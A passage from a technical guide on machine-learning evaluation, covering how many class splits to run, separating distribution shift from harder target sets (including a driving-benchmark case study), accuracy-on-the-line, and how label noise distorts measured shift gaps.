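The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are very few classes. Three classes or three splits can give similar results by chance. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports experiments in which each random seed selected a different topic. The topic appeared to explain 2% of the variance in the results with three seeds, but explained 69% with nine. For small evaluations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard intervals fail and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

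### How often chance picks the winner

Comparisons between methods are usually more precise than single scores, because a class that is hard for one method tends to be hard for another. If two methods' scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, testing both on the same classes multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 − r, relative to testing them on separately drawn classes. Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between few-shot methods using tasks that shared no images. Comparing each method's own confidence interval gave a conclusive result in 57 of them, and comparing the methods task by task did so in 94.

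The usual numbers of classes and splits are often too small. Kirchheim and colleagues tested five detectors of new classes on several image datasets, including CIFAR-100, running 1,000 open-set simulations for each method and dataset. Published comparisons typically average three to five simulations. To imitate such comparisons, Kirchheim and colleagues drew five of the 1,000 results for each method, recorded which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times.

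Five simulations were too few to identify the best method reliably, because no method won nearly every time. ODIN, the newest of the five methods, usually had the best chance of winning, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance on every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, with one of the three scores, every method had a better than 15% chance of winning, including the simple baseline that uses only the network's confidence.

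Kirchheim and colleagues counted how many simulations a significance test needed to detect a difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings of methods across all the datasets, and 1,000 were too few for some pairings.

These results probably overstate the problem for a careful comparison. The significance test treated the two methods' results as unrelated, and the five results for each method seem to have come from separate draws. Running both methods on the same splits would remove the variation they share. A difference that 1,000 simulations can't detect is too small to matter in practice. But the conclusion about common practice holds, and the choice of classes still affects results in newer work. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), results varied noticeably between repeated runs because each run treated different classes as unknown.

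Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, isolated the effect of the test classes by keeping the trained models fixed. Many few-shot benchmarks have only 20 test classes. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over a population of 120 unused ImageNet classes, then drew 20 of those classes at random 100 times. In 15% of the draws, the worse model came out ahead. In another 25%, the better model's lead was more than twice its true size. They repeated this with other populations, models and numbers of classes:

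| True difference (points) | Training classes | Classes in population | Test classes | Order reversed (%) | Lead exaggerated by over 0.5 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 120 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 552 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 64 | 552 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 552 | 160 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 351 | 552 | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 351 | 552 | 160 | 0 | 1 |

With 160 test classes, none of the 100 draws reversed the order. This fits the variance formula, since eight times as many classes should reduce the random error to about a third (1/√8 = 0.35). Reversals may still occur at a low rate, because 100 draws could easily miss an event with a 1% chance per draw. Each draw of 160 also covered more than a quarter of the population, so the draws were more alike than draws from an unlimited supply of classes would be.

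The experiment also shows that testing two models on the same classes makes their comparison more reliable. Across draws of 20 from the 120 classes, a single model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The models' true accuracies differed by 0.5 points, and their ranking reversed in 15% of draws, which suggests that the difference between them had a standard deviation of only about half a point. Twenty classes are therefore too few to estimate a model's accuracy well. They are more useful for choosing between models half a point apart, but still give weak evidence.

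### Validation classes can select the wrong model

Training produces a series of *snapshots*, copies of the model saved after each pass through the data. Few-shot benchmarks usually test the snapshot that scores best on a separate set of validation classes. Setlur and colleagues found that this is often not the best snapshot for the test classes. In one training run, accuracy on the validation classes kept rising while accuracy on the test classes started to fall after the 30th pass.

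On FC-100, a few-shot benchmark that divides CIFAR-100 by superclass, four methods scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower with the snapshot chosen by the rule than with the best snapshot. The methods often differed by less than 1.5 points, so the choice of snapshot could change their order. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because always finding the best snapshot requires seeing the test scores first.

An alternative is to pick the snapshot that does best on new images of the training classes. Setlur and colleagues compared the rules for a model on tieredImageNet and another on CIFAR-FS, which divides the CIFAR-100 classes at random. These are the accuracies on the test classes, in per cent:

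| Choose the snapshot that does best on | tieredImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the training classes | 80.45 | 80.49 |
| Validation classes | 80.05 | 82.65 |
| The test classes themselves | 80.45 | 82.79 |

Neither rule is always better. The builder should choose one before looking at any target scores and use it for every method. Using several groups of source classes for validation in turn would make the choice depend less on one small group, but it would require more training runs.

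### What further splits can add

CIFAR-100 has ten possible pairs of target subclasses in each of its 20 superclasses, which gives 10²⁰ possible splits. That is too many to run, but the average result over randomly chosen splits estimates the average over all of them. If the standard deviation between splits is s, the standard error after K splits is s/√K, so the builder can reduce it by running as many splits as the available compute allows.

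A claim about classes outside CIFAR-100 is different, because every split reuses the same 100 subclasses. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, use this formula for the average of K random splits of one dataset:

variance = σ²/K + τ × (K − 1)/K

Here σ² is the variance of a score from one split, and τ is the covariance between scores from two splits of the same data. As K grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches τ, which only more data can reduce.

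The minimum test set size can be smaller than researchers had assumed. In Eve and colleagues' tests on tissue images and customer reviews, 20 splits could give as much precision as a single test set about 11 times as large. They split examples at random rather than holding out classes, so the gain may not be the same size for class splits.

Training repeatedly on one split is a poor substitute for using several splits, because it averages out the effects of random initial weights but not of the choice of data. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured the sources of variation in five learning tasks. Random initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as resampling the data. Even on the task where it helped most, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was about as precise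 as averaging two fully independent runs. Changing the data split, the initial weights and the order of the training images together was much more precise and took no more computing time.

### Choosing the number of splits and reporting the spread

The number of splits should follow from the precision the builder needs:

1. State the population that the classes represent, and write down the rule that generates the splits, such as "two random target subclasses from each superclass".
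2. Generate about ten splits with identical counts. Train every method on all of them, with new random initial weights each time.
3. Compute the standard deviation s of the scores between splits and, for each pair of methods, the standard deviation of their difference.
4. Choose an acceptable margin of error h and calculate K = (1.96 × s/h)².
5. Run the remaining splits, recompute s, and add more if the margin is still too wide.

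Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 1 point. Estimating a single score to within 1 point takes 35 splits, while estimating the difference to within half a point takes 16. Step 5 is necessary because s is uncertain. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true value could be 0.7 to 1.8 times an estimate from ten splits, and 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate from five.

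If training is expensive, a check by Eve and colleagues can show after three to five splits whether more are worthwhile. It looks at images that two splits both held out, and measures how strongly the two networks' errors on them are correlated. Multiplying this correlation by the fraction of the data held out gives the *redundancy*, ω. The gain from K splits, expressed as the factor by which a single test set would have to grow, is then about

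K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

Two random splits of CIFAR-100 share 16 of their 40 target subclasses on average, which leaves plenty of images to compare. If the correlation is 0.5 and 40% of the subclasses are held out, ω is 0.2. Five splits would then give a gain of 2.8 and twenty a gain of 4.2, and the gain stays below 5 however many splits are used. These figures are only a guide, because the formula comes from random splits of examples. A low gain limits claims beyond the corpus, but further splits can still make the average over CIFAR-100 itself more precise.

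When splits are chosen for their distance, there may be only one hardest split, and repeating it measures only the variation from training randomness. A builder can instead generate thousands of random splits, measure the distance of each, and keep 10 or 20 whose distances fall within a narrow band. This is practical because measuring a distance takes much less compute than training a network.

The report should give the number of classes, images per class and splits, along with the mean score and the standard deviation between splits. A standard error alone is misleading, because it shrinks as the builder adds splits and doesn't measure how far the score on a single split might be from the mean. If the claim extends to other classes, the report should also give an interval that accounts for the choice of classes. For two methods, a result might read: "Over 16 splits, A beat B by 1.1 points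 on average (standard deviation 1.0, 95% interval 0.6 to 1.6) and won on 14."

Counting the splits each method wins is useful because the count can favour a different method than the average does. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on small training sets. XLM-RoBERTa won on most splits but sometimes failed badly in training, so BERT had the slightly higher average. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend calling one method better only if the evidence rules out a 50% chance of it winning and is compatible with a chance of at least 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%.

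Publishing the lists of classes lets others test new methods on the same splits. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) suggests that benchmarks should come with several fixed splits for this reason. If the builder also publishes the score for each split, later users can compare methods split by split.

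## Telling a shift from a harder test set

Even a precisely measured shift gap can be misleading, because the target classes may be harder for any classifier, including one trained on them. In an example from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, a program learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields, then does worse on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, a program trained on them would also do poorly there, and the gap would overstate how much training on European fields hurt performance.

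### Splitting the gap into two parts

Let A(S,T) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on S and tested on unseen images from T. If S is the source and T the target, the shift gap is A(S,S) − A(S,T). Adding and subtracting A(T,T), the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on the target subclasses, gives

A(S,S) − A(S,T) = [A(S,S) − A(T,T)] + [A(T,T) − A(S,T)]

The left-hand bracket is the *difference in difficulty* between the source and the target when each has a classifier trained on its own subclasses. Only the right-hand bracket is an effect of the shift. It is the accuracy lost on the target because the classifier was trained on other subclasses.

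Here are two invented cases with the same 34-point gap:

| | Mostly shift | Half difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, tested on source | 92 | 92 |
| Trained on source, tested on target | 58 | 58 |
| Trained on target, tested on target | 90 | 75 |
| Difference in difficulty | 2 | 17 |
| Training cost | 32 | 17 |

Either part can also be negative. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use the same decomposition for language tasks and give an example. A model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on a second, harder kind. A model trained on the second kind scores only 70 there, so the part of the drop due to training on different text is −5, although the 15-point drop looks like a failure to generalise. In the opposite direction, the model trained on the harder text scores 85 on the easier text, 5 points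 below the model trained on the easier text. This loss is easy to miss because 85 is higher than the 70 it scores on the harder text.

### Training a second classifier on the target

The second classifier needs the same number of training images and subclasses as the first, the same training settings, and test images that it hasn't trained on. In CIFAR-100, using three source and two target subclasses per superclass would give the target classifier a third fewer training images than the source classifier. The simplest fix is to use two subclasses for each and leave out the fifth. Each classifier then trains on 20,000 images, and the source and target test sets have 4,000 images each.

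Many datasets have too little target data to train a model on it alone. *WILDS* therefore replaces part of the source training data with target data, trains on the mixture, and tests on the remaining target data. This model has to fit both source and target data, so it may do worse on the target than a model trained only on target data. The method can therefore underestimate A(T,T) and make the target seem harder than it is.

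*WILDS* gives enough figures for two of its datasets to roughly separate the effect of a harder test set from the effect of the shift. In the first, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 and later. Accuracy in the worst region was about 57% on unseen images from the training years. On the later images, it was 49% when the training data included images from those years and 32% when it didn't. Greater difficulty therefore explains about a third of the 25-point drop. In the second dataset, models estimate wealth in countries absent from training. The corresponding scores, which are correlations, were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.45, so nearly the whole drop came from not training on those countries.

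Santurkar and colleagues retrain only the last layer, which takes less compute than measuring A(T,T) and can substitute for it, though the features are still learned from the source. Their test with crowdworkers also gives evidence about difficulty, but for people rather than models.

#### Exchanging source and target

Testing the target-trained classifier on the source as well gives a fourth number, A(T,S), with no further training. The average of the gaps in the two directions is

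average gap = ½ [A(S,S) + A(T,T) − A(S,T) − A(T,S)]

Averaging the gaps in the two directions cancels the difference in difficulty, because it raises one gap and lowers the other by the same amount. Suppose the target-trained classifier scores 60% on the source in the first invented case and 75% in the second. The reverse gaps are then 30 points and zero, and the averages are 32 and 17. A gap that nearly disappears when the source and target are swapped is a sign that the original target was harder.

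If the builder randomly assigns equal numbers of subclasses to the two sides, neither side is harder on average, so the mean gap over many splits needs no correction for difficulty. In a single split, one side can still be harder. If accuracy on a subclass after training on it has a standard deviation of 10 points across subclasses, the averages of two random sets of 40 typically differ by about 2 points. If the builder instead chooses splits by a score or a distance, one side may be harder even on average, and the difference can be large.

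#### How much difficulty matters in practice

Calderon and colleagues measured both parts in seven language tasks, each with five or six kinds of text and equal amounts of labelled data for each kind. For models fine-tuned on one kind of text, the difference in difficulty explained 75% to 96% of the variation in the gap in five tasks and about 30% in the other two. Some of this relationship is expected, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two parts of the gap. But the high percentages in the five tasks mean that difficulty varied much more there than the loss from training on a different kind of text.

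The average drop due to training was below 4 points in six of the seven tasks, so even modest differences in difficulty could outweigh it. The gaps on Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are 28 points or more. Difficulty would have to differ greatly to explain most of those gaps, which is unlikely because Santurkar and colleagues assigned the subclasses at random.

A builder who wants to know whether a larger distance does more harm should compare it with the training cost rather than the gap. In sentiment classification, the distance between two kinds of text, computed from their word frequencies, had a correlation of 0.73 with the training cost and 0.43 with the gap. The correlations were weaker in most of the other tasks.

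### A case study from driving

*ControlledShifts*, the traffic benchmark by Navarro and colleagues, shows how well one can tell a shift from a harder test set without a model trained on the target data. They split about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's driving data into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained four full models and a simple baseline that receives only the car's own past path, without the map or other road users.

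The main error is roughly the distance, in metres, between the car's true final position and the closest of six predicted ones, plus a penalty for low confidence. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes too close to another road user. The table gives the change from validation scenes, which resemble the training scenes, to test scenes:

| Test scenes | Mean error, all five models (%) | Error of the simple baseline (%) | Mean collision rate (%) |
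|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Most irrelevant road users, masked | +19.6 | +11.4 | −21.9 |
| Most relevant to safety | +9.3 | +2.9 | +25.6 |
| Unusual road layouts | +11.3 | −4.2 | −5.4 |

The random control rules out the possibility that the procedure itself produces the gap, for example because the models were tuned on the validation scenes. It can't rule out that the shifted test set is harder, since a random split makes both sides equally hard.

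The simple baseline is more informative because it never receives data on other road users, so masking can't change its predictions. Its error still rose by 11.4% in the split by irrelevant road users, which means the selected scenes must differ in how the car itself moves. The rise could reflect harder or less familiar movements, but not a failure to ignore irrelevant road users, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

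Subtracting the baseline's 11.4% rise in error from the full models' average rise of 21.6% doesn't give a reliable measure of the shift, because the result depends on the units. The baseline's error rose by a smaller percentage than that of Wayformer, the most accurate full model, but by more metres. It went from 12.0 to 13.4 metres, while Wayformer's went from 2.9 to 3.5.

The collision rate in this split fell by 21.9%, although the predictions got worse. It may have fallen partly because collisions with masked road users are no longer counted. The baseline's collision rate also fell, by 12.5%, even though masking can't have improved its predictions. A builder who looked only at collisions would conclude that the shift made driving safer.

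The split by road layout is the most convincing of the three. Its test scenes are mostly straight corridors, and the baseline did slightly better on them, so they were probably no harder. All four full models did worse, by 7% to 29%. This is good evidence that training on other layouts hurt their performance, but measuring how much would require a model trained on such corridors.

Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, which is not enough to support their conclusion that all the differences are due to the shift. The baseline's error was about 11 on both parts of the random split and about 8 on both parts of the road-layout split, although both splits were drawn from the same 45,000 scenes. Much of that difference probably comes from chance variation between training runs.

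#### Is an extreme tail unfamiliar or just difficult?

When a builder holds out the top 15% of examples on a score, the target contains examples that are rare in training and often harder. For the safety split, Navarro and colleagues deliberately chose the score to capture features that make decisions harder for the car, because they wanted a demanding test of whether models anticipate danger. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means a 9.3% rise in error can't show that the models failed because such scenes were missing from training.

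Mixed training could help show whether the error in the tail comes from unfamiliar scenes or harder ones. The tail has about 6,750 scenes, so a builder could swap 5,000 of them into training in place of 5,000 ordinary scenes and test on the remaining 1,750. If the error on those stayed almost as high, difficulty would be the likelier explanation. The builder could also hold out the lowest 15% instead, which are chosen to be easy. If the error rose there too, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

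Some methods try to separate the causes of a performance drop without retraining on the target. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the drop into three parts: a larger share of examples that are hard but were common in training, a changed relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. This division suits splits where the source and target overlap. When whole subclasses are missing from the source, nearly all of the drop would probably count as "rare or absent", whether or not those subclasses are also hard.

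*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each test image by how much it confuses a trained model, and finds more confusing images in shifted test sets. The score depends on what the model learned from the source, so an image may be confusing because it is hard for any model or because the training data contained nothing like it. Distinguishing these two causes requires a model trained on different data.

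#### Altering only the test scenes

Human annotators had already identified which road users affect the car's behaviour, so Navarro and colleagues argue that masking everyone else in the test scenes should ideally leave the prediction unchanged. They chose the most crowded scenes because masking changes those the most. They also checked that the number of relevant road users was distributed similarly in training and testing.

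Masking most of the traffic at a crowded junction may produce a scene unlike anything in the training data, so a model could do badly on it without having relied on any particular irrelevant car. The masking also removes the road users who don't matter, although Navarro and colleagues describe the test as exposing models to scenes full of them.

Also testing the models on the same crowded scenes without masking would separate the two changes. The difference in results between ordinary scenes and unmasked crowded scenes is the effect of selection, and the difference between the unmasked and masked versions is the effect of masking. The second comparison uses identical scenes, so scene difficulty can't explain the difference in results.

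#### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues point out that a weak model may lose little under a shift because it already performed poorly without one. They therefore report two scores, both based on the ratio of a reference error to the model's error. The reference is the simple baseline's error on the same split for *quality*, and the model's own error on the random split for *stability*. They multiply the ratios for the validation and test scenes, take the square root, and average over five error measures.

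For Wayformer's main error in the split by irrelevant road users, the quality ratio is √(12.019/2.901 × 13.395/3.486) = 3.99, and the stability ratio is √(2.792/2.901 × 2.806/3.486) = 0.88. Values above 1 mean the model did better than the reference.

Quality partly corrects for difficulty, because the baseline is tested on the same scenes, but stability doesn't. Wayformer's stability of 1.03 on the safety split suggests that it performed slightly better than without a shift, yet its error rose by 9.8% from validation to test. Removing the most dangerous scenes from the source had made the validation scenes easier, which raised the stability score. The separate errors are safer to interpret than the stability score, which combines them.

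### When source accuracy already predicts target accuracy

Even if training on source data instead of target data lowers target accuracy, a split is useless for finding robust methods when classifiers rank the same by target accuracy as by source accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on source data against its accuracy on shifted data. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line, a pattern now known as *accuracy on the line*. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on four other image collections with compatible labels, the line explained at least 99% of the variation. Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

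The line is straightest on the *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Su and colleagues' results on Living-17 fit this pattern well. For all five networks, the probit of target accuracy is about 1.03 below the probit of source accuracy. Subtracting 1.03 from each source value gives these predictions:

| Network | Source accuracy (%) | Predicted target accuracy (%) | Actual target accuracy (%) | Shift gap (points) |
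|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 60 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.4 | 59 | 57.3 | 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 58 | 56.8 | 32.4 |
| AlexNet | 86.8 | 53 | 53.8 | 33.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8 | 42 | 42.5 | 37.3 |

Every prediction is within two points, which is inside the margin of error. The transformer has the largest gap, but nothing suggests that it generalises worse than its source accuracy implies. A network on the same line with a source accuracy of 97.7% would have a gap of only 14 points without being unusually robust. Comparing raw gaps therefore mostly favours models with high source accuracy.

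It is fairer to compare a new method with the line that relates models' target accuracy to their source accuracy. Training on less source data moves models along this line, so a builder can fit it with little compute from 10 or 20 networks trained on different amounts of source data. The new method can be called more robust if its target accuracy is clearly above the line at its source accuracy.

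The line can't show whether the target is merely harder, so the target-trained classifier is still necessary. Recht and colleagues' new test sets, whose images differed only slightly from the originals, produce some of the straightest lines.

#### Benchmarks that reward accuracy alone

This pattern may help explain why specialised training methods have shown little advantage over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods on seven groups of datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares methods under one protocol on tasks such as recognising actions in unfamiliar kitchens and finding faults in motors at new speeds, and also reports only marginal gains over ordinary training.

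Either the methods don't work or the tests can't detect that they do. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second explanation. A robust method should ignore *spurious correlations*, cues that predict the label in training but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs, which often show a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients. If a shifted test set keeps such cues, using them raises accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets, and the models fall on a line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in most of the leading datasets they audited, and recommend using datasets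 without it.

Whether to follow that advice depends on the purpose of the split. A split with a strong linear relation between source and target accuracy is a poor choice for testing whether a model relies on misleading cues. But that relation is convenient when estimating how well a classifier will label new kinds of ape, because the model with the best source accuracy is also the best choice for the target.

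On some splits, models' accuracies on the shifted test set don't follow a line when plotted against their source accuracies. Miller and colleagues found one such split in images of tissue from different hospitals, where models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) suggests that such cases become more common as the shift grows, because more cues stop predicting the label. A builder with several splits at increasing distances from the source can check this by fitting a line to the model accuracies on each split.

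An overall line can also hide a part of the target set where higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target images each one got right. They then searched for the subset that showed this reversal. For chest X-rays, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on the full target set and −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of it. On the sketches in PACS, only a small subset showed a reversal.

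These subsets are not just the hardest images, since the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. Choosing the images furthest from the training data didn't find the subsets either, so a large measured distance can't replace this check. The search selects for a reversal, so some of the effect could have been chance, but the reversal also appeared in models not used in the search. The cause is less certain. Automated attempts to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy labels can also reverse the correlation.

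For splits that hold out whole classes, the comparison is between source accuracy and the ability to detect new classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) finds that average detection performance rises with accuracy up to about 76%, the ImageNet accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, and then falls. The pattern also varies between detectors. A builder therefore has to measure both, because the most accurate classifier may not be the best at detecting a held-out class such as willow.

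## Label noise that looks like a shift

All the scores so far treat the recorded labels as correct. Some labels are wrong (*label noise*), and these errors can look like a shift or hide one. If annotators found the target subclasses harder to label than the source subclasses, a classifier will seem to do worse on the target even if it recognises both equally well.

Wrong labels are common in standard test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten such sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used an algorithm to flag examples whose recorded label was unlikely according to a trained model, and crowdworkers then judged the flagged examples. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

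Three newer projects used other methods. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (Pang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined the answers of four vision-language models with those of two error-finding programs. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the CIFAR-10 test labels with about 50 human votes per image.

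| Test set | Wrong labels, 2021 estimate | Wrong labels, newer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 0.4% (Pang and colleagues), 0.8% (Guo) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 5.5% (Pang and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | 5.8% | 13% (Pang and colleagues), about 12% (Volkov and colleagues) |

These rates depend on who judges the labels. In an earlier human relabelling of ImageNet, annotators judged 15.7% of the original labels wrong. Guo found that, for 14% of images, this relabelling and the new one differ on whether the original label is right.

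Pang and colleagues also report that 6,083 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images lack a label they should have. That count is probably far too high, because any two of their six methods were enough to add a label, and one of the models added "apple" to a picture of an oak tree. Some pictures do show two classes, such as a man holding a flatfish, but their recorded label is incomplete rather than wrong.

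### Why noise differs between classes

There are three common models of label noise:

- *Uniform noise*: every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes.
- *Class-dependent noise*: the chance of each mistake depends on the true class but is the same for every image in that class.
- *Example-dependent noise*: the chance also depends on the image, so a blurred or unusual willow is more likely to get a wrong label than a typical one.

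Only uniform noise is sure to affect both sides of a class split equally, and real noise is not uniform. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) showed this with *CIFAR-N*, for which crowdworkers relabelled the CIFAR training images. A label counted as wrong if it differed from the official one. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. A single worker's labels were wrong 17% to 18% of the time, and the majority vote 9.0%. Choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one raised the error rate to 40.2%.

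In CIFAR-N, one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image. Workers chose the wrong fine label for 40.2% of images and the wrong superclass for 25.6%. These rates are far above the 5% to 6% error rate in the official test labels, so CIFAR-N is better evidence about which classes people confuse than about how often the official labels are wrong.

The workers' mistakes were spread very unevenly across classes. Each fine class has 500 training images, but the workers chose "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. They confused about 20% of snakes and worms with each other. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was a wrong class. When the researchers divided each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images, the pattern of mistakes also differed between clusters, much more than class-dependent noise would produce.

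A class split can therefore put more noise on one side. If noise rates vary between CIFAR-100 classes with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the builder picks 40 target classes at random, the two sides' average rates will typically differ by 5 × √(1/40 + 1/60), or about 1 point. A deliberate choice can produce a much larger difference, for example if the target gets the classes that look most alike. Text datasets have the same problem. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) reports that, in one collection of tweets, the error rate was 29.3% on atheism, 41.5% on legalising abortion and 43.9% on feminism. Holding out the tweets on feminism would put the noisiest of these three topics in the target.

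### Unequal noise in the test labels

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is A, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and there are K possible labels. With uniform noise that is independent of the classifier's mistakes, an answer can match the recorded label in two ways. The label is right and so is the answer, which has probability (1 − e)A. Or both are wrong and happen to agree, which has probability e(1 − A)/(K − 1). Therefore

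measured accuracy = (1 − e)A + e(1 − A)/(K − 1)

Suppose a classifier sorts images into the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and is right on 90% of them in both the source and target sets. If 2% of the source labels and 10% of the target labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 88.2% on the source set and 81.1% on the target set. The gap is about 7 points, even though there is no shift.

Equal noise has the opposite effect. If both sides have the same e, subtracting the two measured accuracies gives

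measured gap = true gap × (1 − eK/(K − 1))

so a real gap looks slightly smaller than it is. Su and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a gap of 39.9 points on CIFAR-100. If 5% of the superclass labels were wrong on both sides, the true gap would be 42.1 points.

The relevant e is the error rate of the label the classifier has to predict. In a test on superclasses, a possum recorded as a mouse counts towards e because the mistake changes the superclass, but a willow recorded as an oak doesn't, because both are trees.

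Real labelling mistakes also break the assumption of independence, since classifiers tend to confuse the same classes as annotators. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the wrong labels in test sets more often than smaller networks did, and were less accurate on those images once the labels were corrected. A network that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes loses less measured accuracy than the formula predicts.

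A bound on the true gap doesn't need this assumption. A wrong label can change the result for at most its own image, so measured accuracy lies within the noise rate e of true accuracy, and the measured gap lies within the sum of the two noise rates of the true gap. With rates of 2% and 10%, a measured gap of 7 points is compatible with any true gap from −5 to 19. This range is wide, but noise at these rates can't by itself produce a measured gap of 30 points.

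The target-trained classifier from the previous section partly guards against label noise. Wrong target labels lower its score too, so the resulting drop counts as a difference in difficulty rather than an effect of the training data. But the builder may then mistake badly labelled images for hard ones. If the target's training labels contain the same systematic mistakes as its test labels, the classifier can also learn those mistakes and score too well, which makes the effect of the training data look too large.

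#### Hard test sets collect wrong labels

The danger is greatest when a builder chooses test images because models fail on them, since a model also "fails" whenever the recorded label is wrong. Guo measured this on ImageNet using the new human labels:

| Images kept | Share of all images (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100 | 11.1 |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | about 25 | 28 |
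| Those that four models all get wrong | 10.8 | 41.4 |
| Those that 66 classifiers all get wrong | 3.8 | 61 |

Label noise can look like a shift even in a clean dataset. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong, but the strictest selections with the best classifiers left 13 to 36 images, and about half of these had wrong labels.

It is less clear how much noisier existing shifted test sets are. Volkov and colleagues examined six test sets that share ImageNet's classes, including drawings, unusual photographs and Recht and colleagues' repeat of the original collection. They looked only at images where two very different models gave the same answer, and measured how often that answer contradicted the label, using corrected labels for ImageNet and the recorded labels for the other sets. The rate on the other sets was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet, and they attribute the excess to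 wrong labels.

That inference holds only if the two models are jointly wrong no more often on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which had the highest ratio, because its creators chose images that fool classifiers. An annotator working for Guo judged 10% of ImageNet-A's labels wrong, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. The rate for the same 200 classes in ImageNet is 6.5%, which is within that interval, so there is no clear evidence of extra noise.

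### Images on the wrong side of the split

A split by recorded class puts mislabelled images on the wrong side. If an annotator labelled some willows as oaks and the builder holds out willows, those images stay in the training data, so the held-out class is not fully unseen.

The CIFAR-100 target subclasses have 20,000 left-over training images. If 5.85% of these are mislabelled, as in the test set, that is 1,170 images. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, about 700 of these images would have the label of one of the 60 source subclasses and so enter training, or nearly 18 for each target subclass. The actual number depends on which classes annotators confuse.

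Even a few such images might matter. In Liang and Zou's experiment with cats and dogs, 85 more atypical training images made a large difference. Those images had correct labels, though, and made up a larger share of the training set.

The effect on the score depends on the mistake and on the design:

- If the task is to name the superclass, a willow recorded as an oak teaches the network that willows are trees. This raises target accuracy and shrinks the gap.
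- A possum recorded as a mouse teaches the network the wrong superclass for possums. This can widen the gap.
- If the task is to detect new classes, a willow recorded as an oak teaches the network to accept willows as familiar. The detector then looks worse than it would have been with clean training data.

The same mistakes affect the test set. Suppose a share c of the target test images actually shows source subclasses of the same superclass, such as oaks recorded as willows. If the classifier does as well on them as on other source images,

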